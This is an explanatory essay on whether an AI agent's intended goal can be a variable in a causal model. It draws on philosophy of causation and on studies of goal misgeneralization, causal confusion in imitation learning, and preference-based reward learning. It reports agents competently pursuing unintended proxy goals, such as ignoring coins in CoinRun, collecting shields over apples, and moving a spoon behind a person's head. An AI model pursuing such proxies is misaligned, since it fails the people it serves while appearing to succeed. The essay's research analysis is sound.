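# Is an AI System's Intended Goal a Variable in a Causal Model of Its Environment?

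## What it means for a goal to be a variable

Developers train an artificial agent, a program that chooses actions in some environment, by scoring its behaviour and adjusting the program to raise its scores. An agent can score well in training and still pursue something its designers did not intend. In the video game CoinRun, for example, one trained agent ran to the end of each level and ignored the coin that earned the reward. Researchers call what such an agent pursues a *proxy*, meaning something other than the intended goal whose pursuit scored equally well, or nearly so, during training.

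People often explain these failures by saying that the proxy was "confounded" with the goal. In statistics and the theory of causation, confounding is an association between two variables that a common cause produces, so that the association misstates the effect of one variable on the other. For the explanation to be true in that sense, the goal and the proxy must each be a variable, something that takes different values on different occasions. They must be distinct, so that one could change while the other stayed the same. Some other factor must have caused the association between them in training. The training data must also have been misleading about some effect, such as the effect of reaching the proxy on the agent's reward.

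If the goal is not a variable, no experiment could confirm or refute the explanation. A looser claim might still be true, for instance that training failed to distinguish two descriptions of success, but that claim is about descriptions and would need different evidence.

### Causal models, interventions and confounding

A causal model is a set of variables together with equations or probabilities that describe how each variable depends on its direct causes. Its graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to each of its direct effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* gives an example with three variables. Atmospheric pressure affects both the reading on a barometer and whether a storm arrives, but the reading does not affect the storm. The graph therefore has two arrows, both from pressure.

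Suppose that pressure is low on 30 percent of days, that the barometer reads low on exactly those days, and that storms follow on 80 percent of low-pressure days and 10 percent of the others. Someone who sees a low reading should expect a storm with probability 0.8. Someone who pushes the needle down by hand learns nothing about the weather and should expect a storm at the ordinary rate, which is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31. In symbols:

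P(storm | reading = low) = 0.8

P(storm | do(reading = low)) = 0.31

The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes do(X = x) for an *intervention*, which sets a variable from outside, cutting it off from its usual causes and leaving every other mechanism alone. The probability of a storm is 0.31 whether the needle is pushed down or up, so the reading has no effect on storms. The observed frequencies (80 percent after a low reading, 10 percent after a high one) make the effect look large because pressure is a confounder, influencing both the reading and the chance of a storm.

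A model can represent this difference because its equations run in one direction. Halpern and Hitchcock (2011), in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, compare the equals sign in these equations to an assignment statement in a programming language. The equation for the reading computes it from the pressure, so moving the needle does not change the pressure in the model. To represent an intervention, the modeller replaces one variable's equation with a constant and keeps the other equations.

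Many ways of changing a variable fall short of an intervention in this sense. The philosopher James Woodward set out conditions for an ideal one, which Dong, in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, presents as three. For an intervention on X that aims to reveal the effect of X on Y, they are in plain words:

1. The intervention takes over X completely, so that the usual causes of X no longer influence it.
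2. The intervention does not affect Y by any route that bypasses X.
3. The intervention has no association with other causes of Y that act by a route bypassing X.

The encyclopedia gives an example of how each of the last two can fail. Handing out a drug may raise patients' spirits and so help them recover even if the drug does nothing, in which case the experimenter's action affects recovery by a route other than the drug. If an experimenter checks the air pressure before deciding where to set a barometer's needle, the readings will still be correlated with storms, because the chosen reading depends on the air pressure, which causes storms. Choosing the reading at random avoids this.

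Baetu, in *How interventionist accounts of causation work in experimental practice*, describes confounding as an experimenter would, as a rival explanation of the result that the study has not ruled out. The rival is easy to name in the barometer example because each variable has a clear role. Pressure is the common cause, the reading is the candidate cause, and the storm is the effect. Saying that a proxy was "confounded with the goal" does not by itself assign these roles. The proxy resembles the barometer reading and the reward resembles the storm, but the goal could be the common cause or a second candidate cause alongside the proxy. It could also be another name for the condition under which the agent gets its reward, in which case the explanation has one variable where it needs two.

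### Definitions of goal misgeneralization

Researchers call it *goal misgeneralization* when an agent that did well in training competently pursues an unintended goal in new conditions. Two groups defined the term more precisely in 2022, and their definitions differ.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) concerns reinforcement learning agents, which learn to choose actions that bring high reward. The reward function R, which the paper calls the intended objective, assigns a number to each step, consisting of a state, an action and the state that follows. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the agent earns low reward in a changed environment because it still acts capably but appears to optimize a different reward R′, called its behavioral objective.

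To make "appears to optimize" precise, they compare two hypotheses about a trajectory τ, the full sequence of states and actions in one episode of behaviour. On one hypothesis the system is an agent that pursues some reward function. On the other it is a "device", a policy that simply maps situations to actions without optimizing anything. Each hypothesis averages over many candidates, weighted by their prior probabilities η:

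p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p_agt(τ | R) η_agt(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p_dev(τ | d) η_dev(d)

The definition applies if reward in the new environment is low and p_agt(τ) is greater than p_dev(τ) on average. Bayes' rule then yields a probability for each candidate R′ given the trajectory. The behavioral objective is thus something an observer infers from what the agent does.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) uses a scoring function instead of a reward function. The scoring function measures how well a learned system performs on its training data, so the definition also covers a language model that picks up a task from a few examples in its prompt. In the new setting, the system's behaviour must be inconsistent with the intended goal and consistent with some other one. The system must also still have the capabilities that the intended goal demands, which Shah and colleagues gauge by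 whether a little tuning would make it perform the task well. An agent that acts purposefully in the new setting but could not carry out the intended task would fit the formal definition of Langosco and colleagues, but Shah and colleagues would class it as a failure of capability.

Neither definition treats the goal as a variable in the environment. For Langosco and colleagues, it is a function that scores steps, and for Shah and colleagues, it is a task that an observer can view the behaviour as solving. Langosco and colleagues accordingly give a statistical condition for the failure: some proxy reward must correlate with the intended reward in training and diverge from it later. Two scores can correlate even if nobody could change one while holding the other fixed. For example, temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit correlate perfectly without a common cause. A researcher who infers from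 a correlation that two rewards are confounded is therefore adding a causal claim, which needs its own support.

The word "because" also needs examining in the claim that an agent learned a proxy because of confounding. Shah and colleagues trained an agent in a small grid world where it gained one point for eating an apple and lost one for colliding with a monster. Shields protected the agent but earned no points. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were present almost throughout, so collecting shields made sense. In 200-step test episodes, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields in preference to apples. Yet its training had contained the information needed to tell the two goals apart, since it had received points for eating apples and never for collecting shields. An agent trained on 100-step episodes, which did include situations without monsters,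 behaved almost exactly like one trained on 200-step episodes.

So a model can learn a proxy even when the data do not strictly tie it to the goal. Langosco and colleagues likewise regard the correlation as necessary but not sufficient. In their account, much depends on inductive bias, the tendency of a model and its training method to favour some solutions over others that fit the data equally well.

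### Four senses of "the goal"

The word "goal" can mean at least four things, which are different parts of a causal model or lie outside it. For example, a household robot might receive a typed instruction to fetch a cup.

The *commanded goal* is the instruction or target that the agent receives as an input. The user may type "blue cup" on Monday and "red cup" on Tuesday while the kitchen stays the same, so this goal is an ordinary node with an arrow to the robot's behaviour.

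The *objective function* is the rule that scores states or trajectories. For example, it might give one point if the named cup is on the table at the end of an episode and none otherwise. Because the rule is the same in every episode, it is closer to an equation than to a node in a model of single episodes, and changing the goal in this sense means rewriting the rule. A model whose cases are entire training runs could include the rule as a variable, since developers can train different robots under different rules.

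*Goal attainment* is whether, or how far, an episode satisfied the goal. It varies between episodes, but once the instruction and the rule are in place, the final position of the cups determines whether the robot succeeded. Nobody can make the robot succeed while the named cup stays in the cupboard. This is a *definitional link*, a dependence that holds because one variable's definition mentions others, not because they cause it.

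An agent's *learned goal* is the goal it actually pursues after training. The robot may have learned to fetch whichever cup is nearest the sink. That is a fact about the robot, and a model of the kitchen has no node for it. A larger model that included the robot's internal workings might have a node for the learned goal, with training among its causes and movement among its effects.

A claim of confounding can be true in one of these senses and meaningless in another. Suppose the household asks for the blue cup only after running the dishwasher, and whoever empties the dishwasher leaves that cup beside the sink. Running the dishwasher is then a common cause of the instruction and the cup's location, so the two are confounded. It would make no sense to call "the robot succeeded" and "the named cup is on the table" confounded, because the scoring rule defines the first as the second.

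### Tests for a good variable

McDonald's *Causal Models and Metaphysics* lists three conditions that all philosophers who work with causal models accept. The values of a variable must be exclusive, so that it never has two at once, and exhaustive, so that it always has one. The values of different variables must be distinct, meaning that they can occur together.

Halpern and Hitchcock show how a model goes wrong when it breaks such rules. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. A modeller who uses a single variable, with value 1 if Suzy's rock hits and 0 if Billy's does, cannot represent both rocks hitting, neither hitting, or an intervention on one rock alone. A variable that records whether an agent "pursued the goal or the proxy" runs the same risk, since an agent may pursue both, or nothing in particular. Some variables also carry presuppositions, and have no correct value when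 these are false. A variable for whether Jones dies just before turning 80 or lives on presupposes that Jones was born, and a variable for whether the robot carried out its instruction on a given day presupposes that someone gave it one.

An example of a failure of logical independence comes from the philosopher David Lewis. Martha says "hello" loudly. Had she not said "hello", she would not have said it loudly, yet saying it did not cause her to say it loudly. A model with separate variables for saying "hello" and saying it loudly would permit an intervention that sets the first to "no" and the second to "yes", which is impossible. Goal attainment likewise depends logically, rather than causally, on the states that define it.

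In *Downward Causation and Levels*, Woodward generalizes the point into a requirement called *independent fixability*. It must be possible to set each variable, by an intervention, to any value it can take individually while independent interventions set every other variable to any of its own values. "Possible" here is broader than "causally possible". Only logic, mathematics, the meaning of the terms or certain structural facts about the system can rule out a combination of values, so a combination that never occurs in nature may still be possible.

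In one of Woodward's examples, the Hodgkin-Huxley model of the nerve impulse, the voltage across a neuron's membrane influences the ion channels embedded in that membrane. The voltage and the channels are distinct enough to be cause and effect because experimenters can hold the voltage at a chosen level with a device called a voltage clamp, and can alter the channels separately through other interventions. They qualify even though the case resembles a whole acting on its own parts, which many philosophers reject. A goal that concerns an entire episode is therefore not disqualified merely because the agent's steps are parts of the episode. Whether it qualifies depends on whether the goal and the steps can take every combination of values.

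The other example is the desire to drink beer, which philosophers once argued could not cause drinking because the two were logically connected. Woodward replies that a person can have the desire and abstain, or drink out of politeness without it, so the variables pass the test. If drinking were defined so that it always implied the desire, the variables would fail and the desire would not be a cause. The same choice of definition arises for learned goals. Shah and colleagues attribute a goal to a system without requiring that the system represent it internally. If a goal is only a pattern in the system's behaviour, it cannot also be a separate cause of that behaviour, but it might be one if it consists in some internal state of the system.

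Modellers can disagree about what counts as possible. McDonald considers a railway line that divides into two tracks. If only one train exists, it cannot occupy both tracks, so "left track occupied" and "right track occupied" are not distinct, but they are distinct if there could have been a second train. Whether a goal and its proxy are distinct may likewise depend on whether the modeller counts environments absent from training as possible.

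A harder dispute is over what an experimenter should hold fixed when variables have non-causal links. Woodward (2011), in *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion*, argues that some well-known philosophical arguments are mistaken because they require experimenters to control for the wrong things. He later proposed that an experimenter testing what a variable causes should not control for the lower-level facts that make up that variable. Baetu objects that this leaves some rival explanations untested, and that a study that cannot distinguish between rival explanations cannot be conclusive. For goals, the objection has little force when the designers wrote the scoring rule themselves, because they stipulated which states make up success, but it has more force when that depends on someone's opinion of what a word such as "helpful" covers.

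The remaining test is whether there is a clear way to measure the variable and to set it, or intervene on it. If nobody can tell from the record of an episode which value the variable took, no data can provide evidence about its effects. Dong proposes that an intervention is well defined when the effect in question has a determinate size under conceivable ideal interventions and the intervention at hand allows researchers to identify that effect reasonably clearly. The ideal intervention need not be feasible. For example, no one can double the distance from the earth to the moon, but physicists can use Newtonian mechanics to work out what would happen to the tides. A variable fails the test if people can set it to the same value in several ways that have different effects, a problem called ambiguous manipulation.

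Dong concludes that when two variables are logically connected, the effect of one on the other is undefined, not zero. A poor choice of variables can also produce misleading associations without any confounding. Adjusting for a common cause does not remove these associations, so the researcher has to choose other variables. The claim that a goal and a proxy were confounded can therefore be false, or it can be neither true nor false for lack of suitable variables.

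### How free the choice of variables is

Halpern and Hitchcock say that no single set of variables is the correct one for a causal model. An engineer asked for the cause of a traffic accident may cite the design of the road, while a psychologist may cite the driver's recent breakup, and each can build a model that includes the cause they cite. If all causal claims are relative to a choice of variables, then whether a proxy was confounded with a goal might depend on who built the model.

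Halpern and Hitchcock accept part of this. The choice of variables is to some extent subjective, but the equations are not: once a modeller has settled on the variables, the world determines which equations correctly describe the results of interventions. Bad choices also reveal themselves. In one of their examples a careless camper will go camping in June unless there is a forest fire in May, and if he goes, he will start a fire. Let C be 1 if he goes camping and F be 1 if there is a fire at any time. He goes only if there is no fire, so C = 1 − F. His going brings a fire, so F = C. No values satisfy both equations. With separate variables for a fire in May (F₁) and a fire in June (F₂), the trouble disappears:

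C = 1 − F₁

F₂ = C × (1 − F₁)

The faulty variable merged everything that happened over a period into one value. A variable for goal attainment often does the same, so the example is a reason to be careful about where in an episode such a variable belongs, but it does not show that every summary of an episode is defective.

Woodward goes further and holds that some variables are better than others for causal analysis, because they better serve its aim of finding out what would happen under interventions. Good variables allow researchers to express the dependencies that exist, permit unambiguous interventions, and have relations that continue to hold when circumstances change. They also tend to give sparse graphs, whereas a graph with an arrow between every pair of variables conveys little. People choose the aim, but the system under study determines which variables serve it.

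Whether this removes all relativity is a separate question. In 2003 Woodward defined causation relative to a set of variables, and in 2008 he dropped that relativity from his most general notion of a cause. *Variable relativity of causation is good* (2022) defends the earlier version, arguing that people who want to manipulate a system must first decide what belongs to it and what lies outside it. The disagreement has limited practical effect for goals. Someone who asks whether a proxy was confounded with a goal usually wants to know what the agent will do when the two diverge. A set of variables in which they cannot diverge is unsuited to that question under either version.

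An intended goal could be one of three things in a causal model of an AI system's environment. The first is a node whose value someone can set while holding the other variables fixed. If so, the goal and a proxy can be confounded in the literal sense, and an experiment can test for this.

The goal may be a function of variables in the model rather than a variable itself, as the area of a rectangle is a function of its length and width. Changing the goal's value then requires changing the variables that define it, and any confounding must lie among those variables. Some diagrams give such a function its own node, the utility node, which holds the score. Whether that makes the score a variable like the others needs a separate argument.

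The goal may also be an evaluation of a whole trajectory of behaviour, which cannot be determined from any single moment. If the model has a node for every step and the evaluation follows a rule that someone can write down, the goal is a function of very many nodes. If the evaluation depends on a judge who follows no such rule, it is less clear what setting the goal to a value would involve.

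## Brake lights and commanded goals: cases where confounding is literal

Some failures of trained agents are cases of confounding in the literal sense. The best-known case comes from imitation learning, in which a program learns to act by copying an expert's recorded demonstrations. In its simplest form, behavioural cloning, the program learns to predict the expert's action from what the expert observed at the time.

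### A driver that copies the brake light

In an example from de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine's *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019), two identical neural networks learn to drive from the same recordings. One sees the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other sees the same images with the dashboard masked. Both networks predict the expert's recorded actions well, but only the one that cannot see the dashboard drives well on the road, because the other has learned to brake when the light is on.

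Since the light is an effect of braking, the network may seem to have mistaken an effect for a cause, which is a different error from confounding. The confounder appears once the model has separate variables for successive moments. Let Z stand for everything at the previous moment, both what the expert observed and what the expert did. The relevant part of the graph is then:

brake light ← Z → pedestrian in the road → braking

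If the expert was braking for a pedestrian a moment ago, the brake light is on now, and the pedestrian is probably still there, so the expert keeps braking. The earlier situation is a common cause of the light and, through the pedestrian, the current braking, so the causal graph has no arrow from the light to the braking.

Some invented numbers show the size of the error. Suppose that the expert brakes in 10 percent of video frames, that another braking frame follows 95 percent of these, and that the light in each frame shows whether the expert braked in the frame before. Then:

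P(braking | light = on) = 0.95

P(braking | do(light = on)) = 0.10

Switching the brake light on by hand would not make the expert brake more often. But a network that brakes exactly when the light is on matches the expert's braking in 99 percent of frames, because it is wrong only when braking starts or stops. On the road it would never brake, because the light stays off until the network brakes.

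The extra information therefore made the imitator worse, because it learned to rely on the brake light, an easy predictor that works only while the expert is driving. Once the imitator chooses the actions, the light reflects the imitator's own past behaviour. The pedestrian is still a good reason to brake. De Haan and colleagues prove, under mild assumptions, that a learner must have the expert's causal graph to match the expert's response to every intervention on the observations.

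*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* describes experiments designed to make imitators perform worse by giving them more information. They used five standard control tasks: MountainCar (driving a weak car up a hill), Hopper (a simulated one-legged robot) and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. In one condition, the observations included the expert's previous action, as an extra number or as a symbol on the screen. In the other, random noise replaced the number, or the screen had no symbol. All the imitators had near-zero error on demonstrations held out from training. Imitators without the previous action earned rewards that approached the expert's as the number of demonstrations grew, while those with it needed many more demonstrations or never caught up. In Pong, the imitator that saw the previous action predicted the expert better but played worse.

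De Haan and colleagues also cite driving results from Dequan Wang and colleagues, who trained imitators in the game Grand Theft Auto V. An imitator that saw the car's past positions predicted held-out data better than one that did not (a perplexity of 0.834 against 0.989). But when driving, it covered little more than half the distance (145 against 269) and had more collisions (6.49 against 3.38, with wide variation). De Haan and colleagues call this strong evidence of causal confusion in realistic driving. The control tasks are better evidence because the experimenters added the misleading variable themselves and could compare results with and without it.

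### Finding the right graph by intervention

Each observed feature either influences the expert or does not, so n features allow 2ⁿ possible graphs. De Haan and colleagues trained one network to choose actions under any of these graphs. During training they hid a random selection of features and gave the network a list of the hidden ones as input. The trained network represents a family of policies, one for each hypothesis about which features influence the expert.

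Recorded demonstrations were not enough to choose between these hypotheses. In MountainCar, the previous action shared 0.654 bits of information with the expert's next action, while the two real causes shared 0.377 and 0.707 bits. When the analysis controlled for the previous moment, all three figures fell below 0.03 bits, which would wrongly suggest that none of the features was a cause. The figures fell because the previous moment almost determines the present state, so the present state adds hardly any information.

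The researchers therefore gathered new evidence with two kinds of intervention:

- **Expert queries.** They ran the family of policies, picked out the situations in which its members disagreed most, and asked the expert what to do there. A graph gained support if its policy predicted the answers.
- **Policy execution.** They let the imitator follow one graph's policy for an episode and recorded the total reward. Graphs whose policies earned more gained support, and no expert had to be available.

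On MountainCar and Hopper, both methods identified the correct graph. Policy execution closed most of the gap in reward within tens of episodes, while a rival method, generative adversarial imitation learning, needed about 1,500 on Hopper. On Pong and UpNDown, policy execution did as well as comparable imitators that had never seen the symbol. Expert queries were ineffective in the Atari games, and the researchers attributed this to agreement with the expert being an imperfect predictor of reward. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) later proposed a third kind of intervention, setting an episode's starting state, which requires neither expert answers nor rewards.

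The confounding description fits this case because the graph has nodes for the expert's action, which is the thing to be explained, and for each candidate cause. An experimenter can switch on the brake light with or without a pedestrian in the road, so the candidates pass the test of independent fixability. The graph has no node for a goal. The expert presumably wants to arrive safely, but the imitator's error concerns only which observations the expert responds to. Reward serves as evidence for choosing between graphs, not as a variable in them. The graph in *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025) also has nodes for observations, actions and unmeasured influences, but none for a goal.

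The choice of variables mattered even here. De Haan and colleagues applied a fixed random rotation to MountainCar's three state variables. The new variables carried the same information, but each mixed real causes with the previous action, so hiding one no longer removed only the previous action. The rotation lowered the imitator's reward from −140 to −165 with expert queries, and from −137 to −145 with policy execution.

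### How common the problem is

*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) points out that de Haan and colleagues planted the misleading variable in their control tasks. It studies a more natural version, in which the imitator infers the expert's previous action from a history of observations. In *Can Active Sampling Reduce Causal Confusion in Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2023), Gupta, Rudner and colleagues displayed the previous action on the screen in 20 Atari games. Agents that learned from recorded play and rewards were confused by it in only a few games.

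They also built a small traffic simulation in which a tile flashed yellow, like a brake light, whenever the vehicle in front was stationary. Obeying the tile gave the best action in 98 percent of the data. Agents that could see the tile eventually reached the same solution as agents that could not, but took four times as many training steps.

More data and larger networks can also help. Yue, Salia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning*, trained imitators with up to 1.2 billion parameters on more than 8,300 hours of human video-game play. As data and model size grew, the imitators relied more consistently on the real causes of the players' actions. In such cases the data already favour the correct policy, and the difficulty is getting the network to learn it.

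Scale helps less if the learner cannot observe the common cause. Kirk and Krueger (2022), in *Causal Confusion as an Argument against the Scaling Hypothesis*, imagine a person who wears shorts and buys ice cream when the sun shines, and a model that has data on the clothes and the purchases but not the weather. Suppose that when wearing shorts, the person buys ice cream on 90 percent of sunny days and 25 percent of dull ones. In a climate where four in five of the days in shorts are sunny, the person buys ice cream on 77 percent of them, but where only one in five is sunny, the figure is 38 percent. No single figure is right for both climates, and data from more places only change the average. This limit does not apply to the brake-light example, because the pedestrian is visible.

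### Agents that receive their goal as an input

A goal can enter such a graph if the agent receives it as an input. In goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, a single policy chooses an action a based on the current state s and a commanded goal g. De Haan and colleagues mention such tasks in a footnote, where they treat the goal as a component of the observed state that stays constant throughout an episode.

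Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *DSAP*, argue that these agents fail on new goals partly because of confounding between the state and the goal. In their graph, an unobserved factor z influences both, which opens a path from the state to the action:

s ← z → g → a

Statisticians call this a backdoor path because it begins with an arrow pointing into s. It creates an association between s and a that is not an effect of s. In one example, a robot arm learns to lift a cube and is then given a sphere. The object's shape, z, changes both what the robot sees and the state the robot has to bring about.

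The household robot can serve as a worked example, with running the dishwasher as z. Suppose that the dishwasher has run on half of all days. On those days the blue cup is by the sink with probability 0.9 and, independently, the household asks for it with probability 0.9. On other days both probabilities are 0.1, and the household asks for the red cup whenever it does not want the blue one. The robot obeys every request and takes no account of where the blue cup is. Even so, on days when the blue cup is by the sink, the robot fetches it 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 percent of the time. To find the effect of the cup's location, an analyst averages over the requests at their ordinary frequencies:

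P(a | do(s)) = Σ_g P(a | s, g) P(g)

The household asks for the blue cup on half of all days, so the answer is 0.5 wherever the cup is. A second robot ignores requests and fetches the blue cup exactly when the cup is by the sink. It would satisfy 82 percent of requests under these conditions, but asking for the blue cup while it is in the cupboard would expose the error. Anyone can make either request wherever the cup is, so the commanded goal is a variable in the full sense and is literally confounded with the state.

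Wang and colleagues cannot do this averaging directly, because z is unobserved and the test goals are unavailable during training. They instead use a learned causal graph of the environment's dynamics, which records how the action and each part of the state affect each part of the next state. Their agent uses this graph to filter irrelevant features out of the state and also gives it to the policy as an input, averaging over several sampled graphs.

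They tested the method on a simulated robot arm under changed conditions. Over ten training runs, it averaged success rates of 94.6 percent at lifting, 96.9 percent at wiping and 89.9 percent at stacking. The best rival method on each task reached 90.1, 81.6 and 86.9 percent. With standard deviations of around ten points, the lead is convincing only for wiping. Without the filtered state, success fell to between 58 and 72 percent, and using a deliberately wrong graph also lowered it.

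These results support the method more than the causal explanation behind it. In the wiping task, the changed condition was extra friction on the table, which is not obviously a common cause of the state and the goal. A direct test would be to assign goals at random during training, which removes the arrow from z to g, and check whether the failures on new goals disappear.

The arrow from the goal to the dynamics in the method's own graph is also doubtful. Wang and colleagues include it because the goal varies when the properties of the goal object vary, but then the object, not the goal, changes the dynamics. Giving the robot a different command would not change how a cube slides.

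The reward is also linked by definition to the state and the commanded goal. A goal g is an assignment of values to the state s, and the reward is 1 if s = g and 0 otherwise. The state and the commanded goal can be confounded with each other, but once both are fixed, nobody can set the reward separately.

### From a wrong cause to a wrong goal

Some researchers go further and treat goal misgeneralization as a direct consequence of causal confusion. *Addressing Goal Misgeneralization with Natural Language Interfaces*, a master's thesis at the University of Amsterdam, starts from this view. On this view, if a feature correlates with the true cause of an outcome during training and is easier to learn than that cause, the agent learns to rely on the feature. When the two stop correlating in new conditions, the agent still follows the feature and so pursues the wrong goal.

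Kirk and Krueger make a more cautious claim, that an agent confused about objects related to its goals *might* competently pursue changes that do not increase the reward used in training. In their example, an agent whose task is to get a person to buy ice cream might recommend shorts, to no effect. The confounding is literal, because sunshine leads people both to wear shorts and to buy ice cream. But the agent may still have the right goal and be mistaken only about the means, so the stronger claim would still have to establish that its goal is wrong. One test would be to show the agent that shorts do not lead to purchases. An agent that still wanted to sell ice cream would then stop recommending them, whereas one that had come to value shorts for their own sake would continue. A commenter on the post objected that causal confusion is much more a problem of capabilities than of alignment,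 which seems right for the first kind of agent.

In a similar case, the brake-light imitator fails to brake, rather than driving skilfully to the wrong destination. Goal misgeneralization requires competence, so this is causal confusion without goal misgeneralization. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) draws the same distinction, noting that past work studied causal confusion as a cause of complete failure, but that such confusion can also lead agents to optimize for incorrect goals.

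Goal misgeneralization can also arise without confounding. The shield-collecting agent of Shah and colleagues is an example. During training, shields protected it from losing points, so intervening to give it a shield would have raised its expected score. At least part of the association between shields and reward was therefore causal.

Whether a wrong cause implies a wrong goal depends on the sense of "goal", and for commanded goals it does. The robot that goes by the blue cup's location bases its action on the wrong variable, and as a result it fetches a cup that nobody requested. The command is a variable in the graph, so an experimenter can vary it alone and watch whether the robot responds.

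However, the conclusion is usually about the learned goal, and the imitation graph, which describes the road and the expert, has no node for that. Even if a larger graph included the imitator's internal state, the argument would still need the premise that the agent pursues the feature it has learned to rely on. An agent can use a feature only as a cue, as the imitator does when it reacts to the brake light without doing anything to turn it on.

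An experiment by Gupta and colleagues fits the argument better. Their agents learned to reach a target in a maze from 6,000 recorded episodes with the target in the top-right corner and 200 with it in a random place. The agents that did poorly when the target was elsewhere could still reach the top-right corner of hard mazes, so they had kept their skill at navigating. Gupta and colleagues describe them as confused about the location of the goal. "Goal" here means an object in the maze, and its position is an ordinary variable that an experimenter can set. Agents trained more often on the examples they were most uncertain about matched the standard method's best score in half the steps, so the 200 episodes contained usable information about the difference between the target and the corner.

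### When the agent has to learn the reward

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) includes a goal, in the sense of an objective function, in its causal graph. In preference-based reward learning, a program fits a reward function to pairs of trajectories, each labeled with which one is better. An agent then learns to maximize that function. In the paper's graph, some features of the state cause the true reward, and the reward causes the label. Other features correlate with those causes but don't affect the reward.

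The value of the reward node in this graph is a score. A program that learns the wrong objective function has the wrong equation for that score, rather than the wrong value for a "goal" variable.

Tien and colleagues trained reward functions for three simulated robot tasks on 52,326 comparisons each, which they labeled using a known true reward. They then compared agents that maximized the learned reward with agents that maximized the true one.

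| Task | Learned reward's accuracy on new comparisons | Success rate with learned reward | Success rate with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The learned reward functions scored the unsuccessful agents higher than the successful ones, so the problem was the rewards, not the agents' ability to maximize them.

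Tien and colleagues call all three failures causal confusion, but the failures differ in kind. In the reaching task, the robot folded its arm and spun. A joint's speed and the distance between the arm's tip and the target are distinct variables, because the arm can pass through the same position quickly or slowly. The two could therefore be confounded, and removing speeds and other irrelevant features from the input greatly improved performance.

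In the feeding task, the program learned to reward a low *signed* difference between the positions of the spoon and the mouth instead of a small distance, so the robot moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head. The distance is the absolute value of the difference, so nobody can set the difference to −3 centimetres and the distance to 5. The two measures rose and fell together because most training trajectories approached the mouth from the front, and no common cause is needed to explain this. The remedy is also different, because trajectories that start behind the head would reveal the correct equation, but no experiment could vary the distance while holding the signed difference fixed.

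Tien and colleagues distinguish their problem from goal misgeneralization, in which an agent trained throughout with the correct reward still learns to pursue something else. The robot that moved the spoon behind the person's head did what its objective function rewarded. Correcting that function would remove this error, but the agent could still learn a goal that differs from the corrected function.

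## Total cholesterol: a variable that can be set in more than one way

In the feeding task, a distance of 5 centimetres between the spoon and the mouth could mean that the spoon was in front of the face or behind the head. Someone told to "set the distance to 5 centimetres" still has to choose where the spoon goes, and what happens next may depend on that choice. Variables computed from others often have this problem, because their values don't determine the values of the variables they were computed from. Philosophers usually discuss the problem with an example about cholesterol.

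### One cholesterol level, two levels of risk

In *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, Spirtes and Scheines imagine researchers who conclude from observational data that high cholesterol causes heart disease and recommend diets that lower cholesterol. Unknown to them, cholesterol comes in two kinds: low-density lipoprotein (LDL), which causes heart disease, and high-density lipoprotein (HDL), which prevents it. Diets differ in how much they change each kind, so trials of different diets give different results.

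Spirtes and Scheines use invented probabilities in their example. HDL is high in 20 percent of people and LDL, independently, in 40 percent. Total cholesterol (TC) is low when both are low, medium when only one is high, and high when both are high. The combinations of HDL and LDL give four groups of people. The last column of the table shows the probabilities of heart disease in a second version of the example, which is otherwise the same.

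| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Share of people | Heart disease, first version | Heart disease, second version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | 48% | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| low | high | medium | 32% | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| high | low | medium | 12% | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| high | high | high | 8% | 0.3 | 0.8 |

Suppose a doctor in the first version wants to set a patient's total cholesterol to medium. One way is to make HDL low and LDL high, which gives a heart disease probability of 0.8. The other is to make HDL high and LDL low, which gives 0.1. The rate in the whole population is 0.48, so setting total cholesterol to medium could greatly raise or greatly lower an average person's risk. Spirtes and Scheines call such a manipulation ambiguous.

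Observational data conceal the ambiguity. Among people whose total happens to be medium, the rate of heart disease (HD) is:

P(HD | TC = medium) = (0.32 × 0.8 + 0.12 × 0.1) / (0.32 + 0.12) = 0.268 / 0.44 ≈ 0.61

The risk of 0.61 for people with medium cholesterol is an average of the two groups' risks, 0.8 and 0.1, weighted by how common each combination of HDL and LDL is. If high HDL became more common, the average would fall, even if HDL and LDL still affected the heart in the same way.

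A randomized trial would not reveal the problem either. If the drug raised HDL and lowered LDL, the treated patients would have a risk of 0.1, and repeating the trial with the same drug would give the same result. Spirtes and Scheines point out that nothing in the trial would show that the result depended on how the drug produced a medium level. They regard 0.1 on its own as a misleading answer to the question of what medium cholesterol does. It would be better to report both possible results, assign probabilities to the different ways of reaching a medium level, or say "can't tell".

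### A good target for one effect and a bad one for another

In the second version, only the total matters for heart disease. Both ways of producing a medium level give a 0.3 probability of heart disease, which is also the observed rate among people with medium cholesterol. Spirtes and Scheines call the effect of this manipulation determinate. A doctor could use total cholesterol to control heart disease without knowing that it has two components.

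But the model also includes Disease 1, which depends on HDL alone. Its probability is 0.9 when HDL is high and 0.2 when HDL is low. A patient with medium total cholesterol could therefore have either probability, depending on whether the doctor reached that level with high or low HDL. So whether total cholesterol is a suitable cause depends on the effect, since in the same population it is a good target for preventing heart disease but a bad one for preventing Disease 1.

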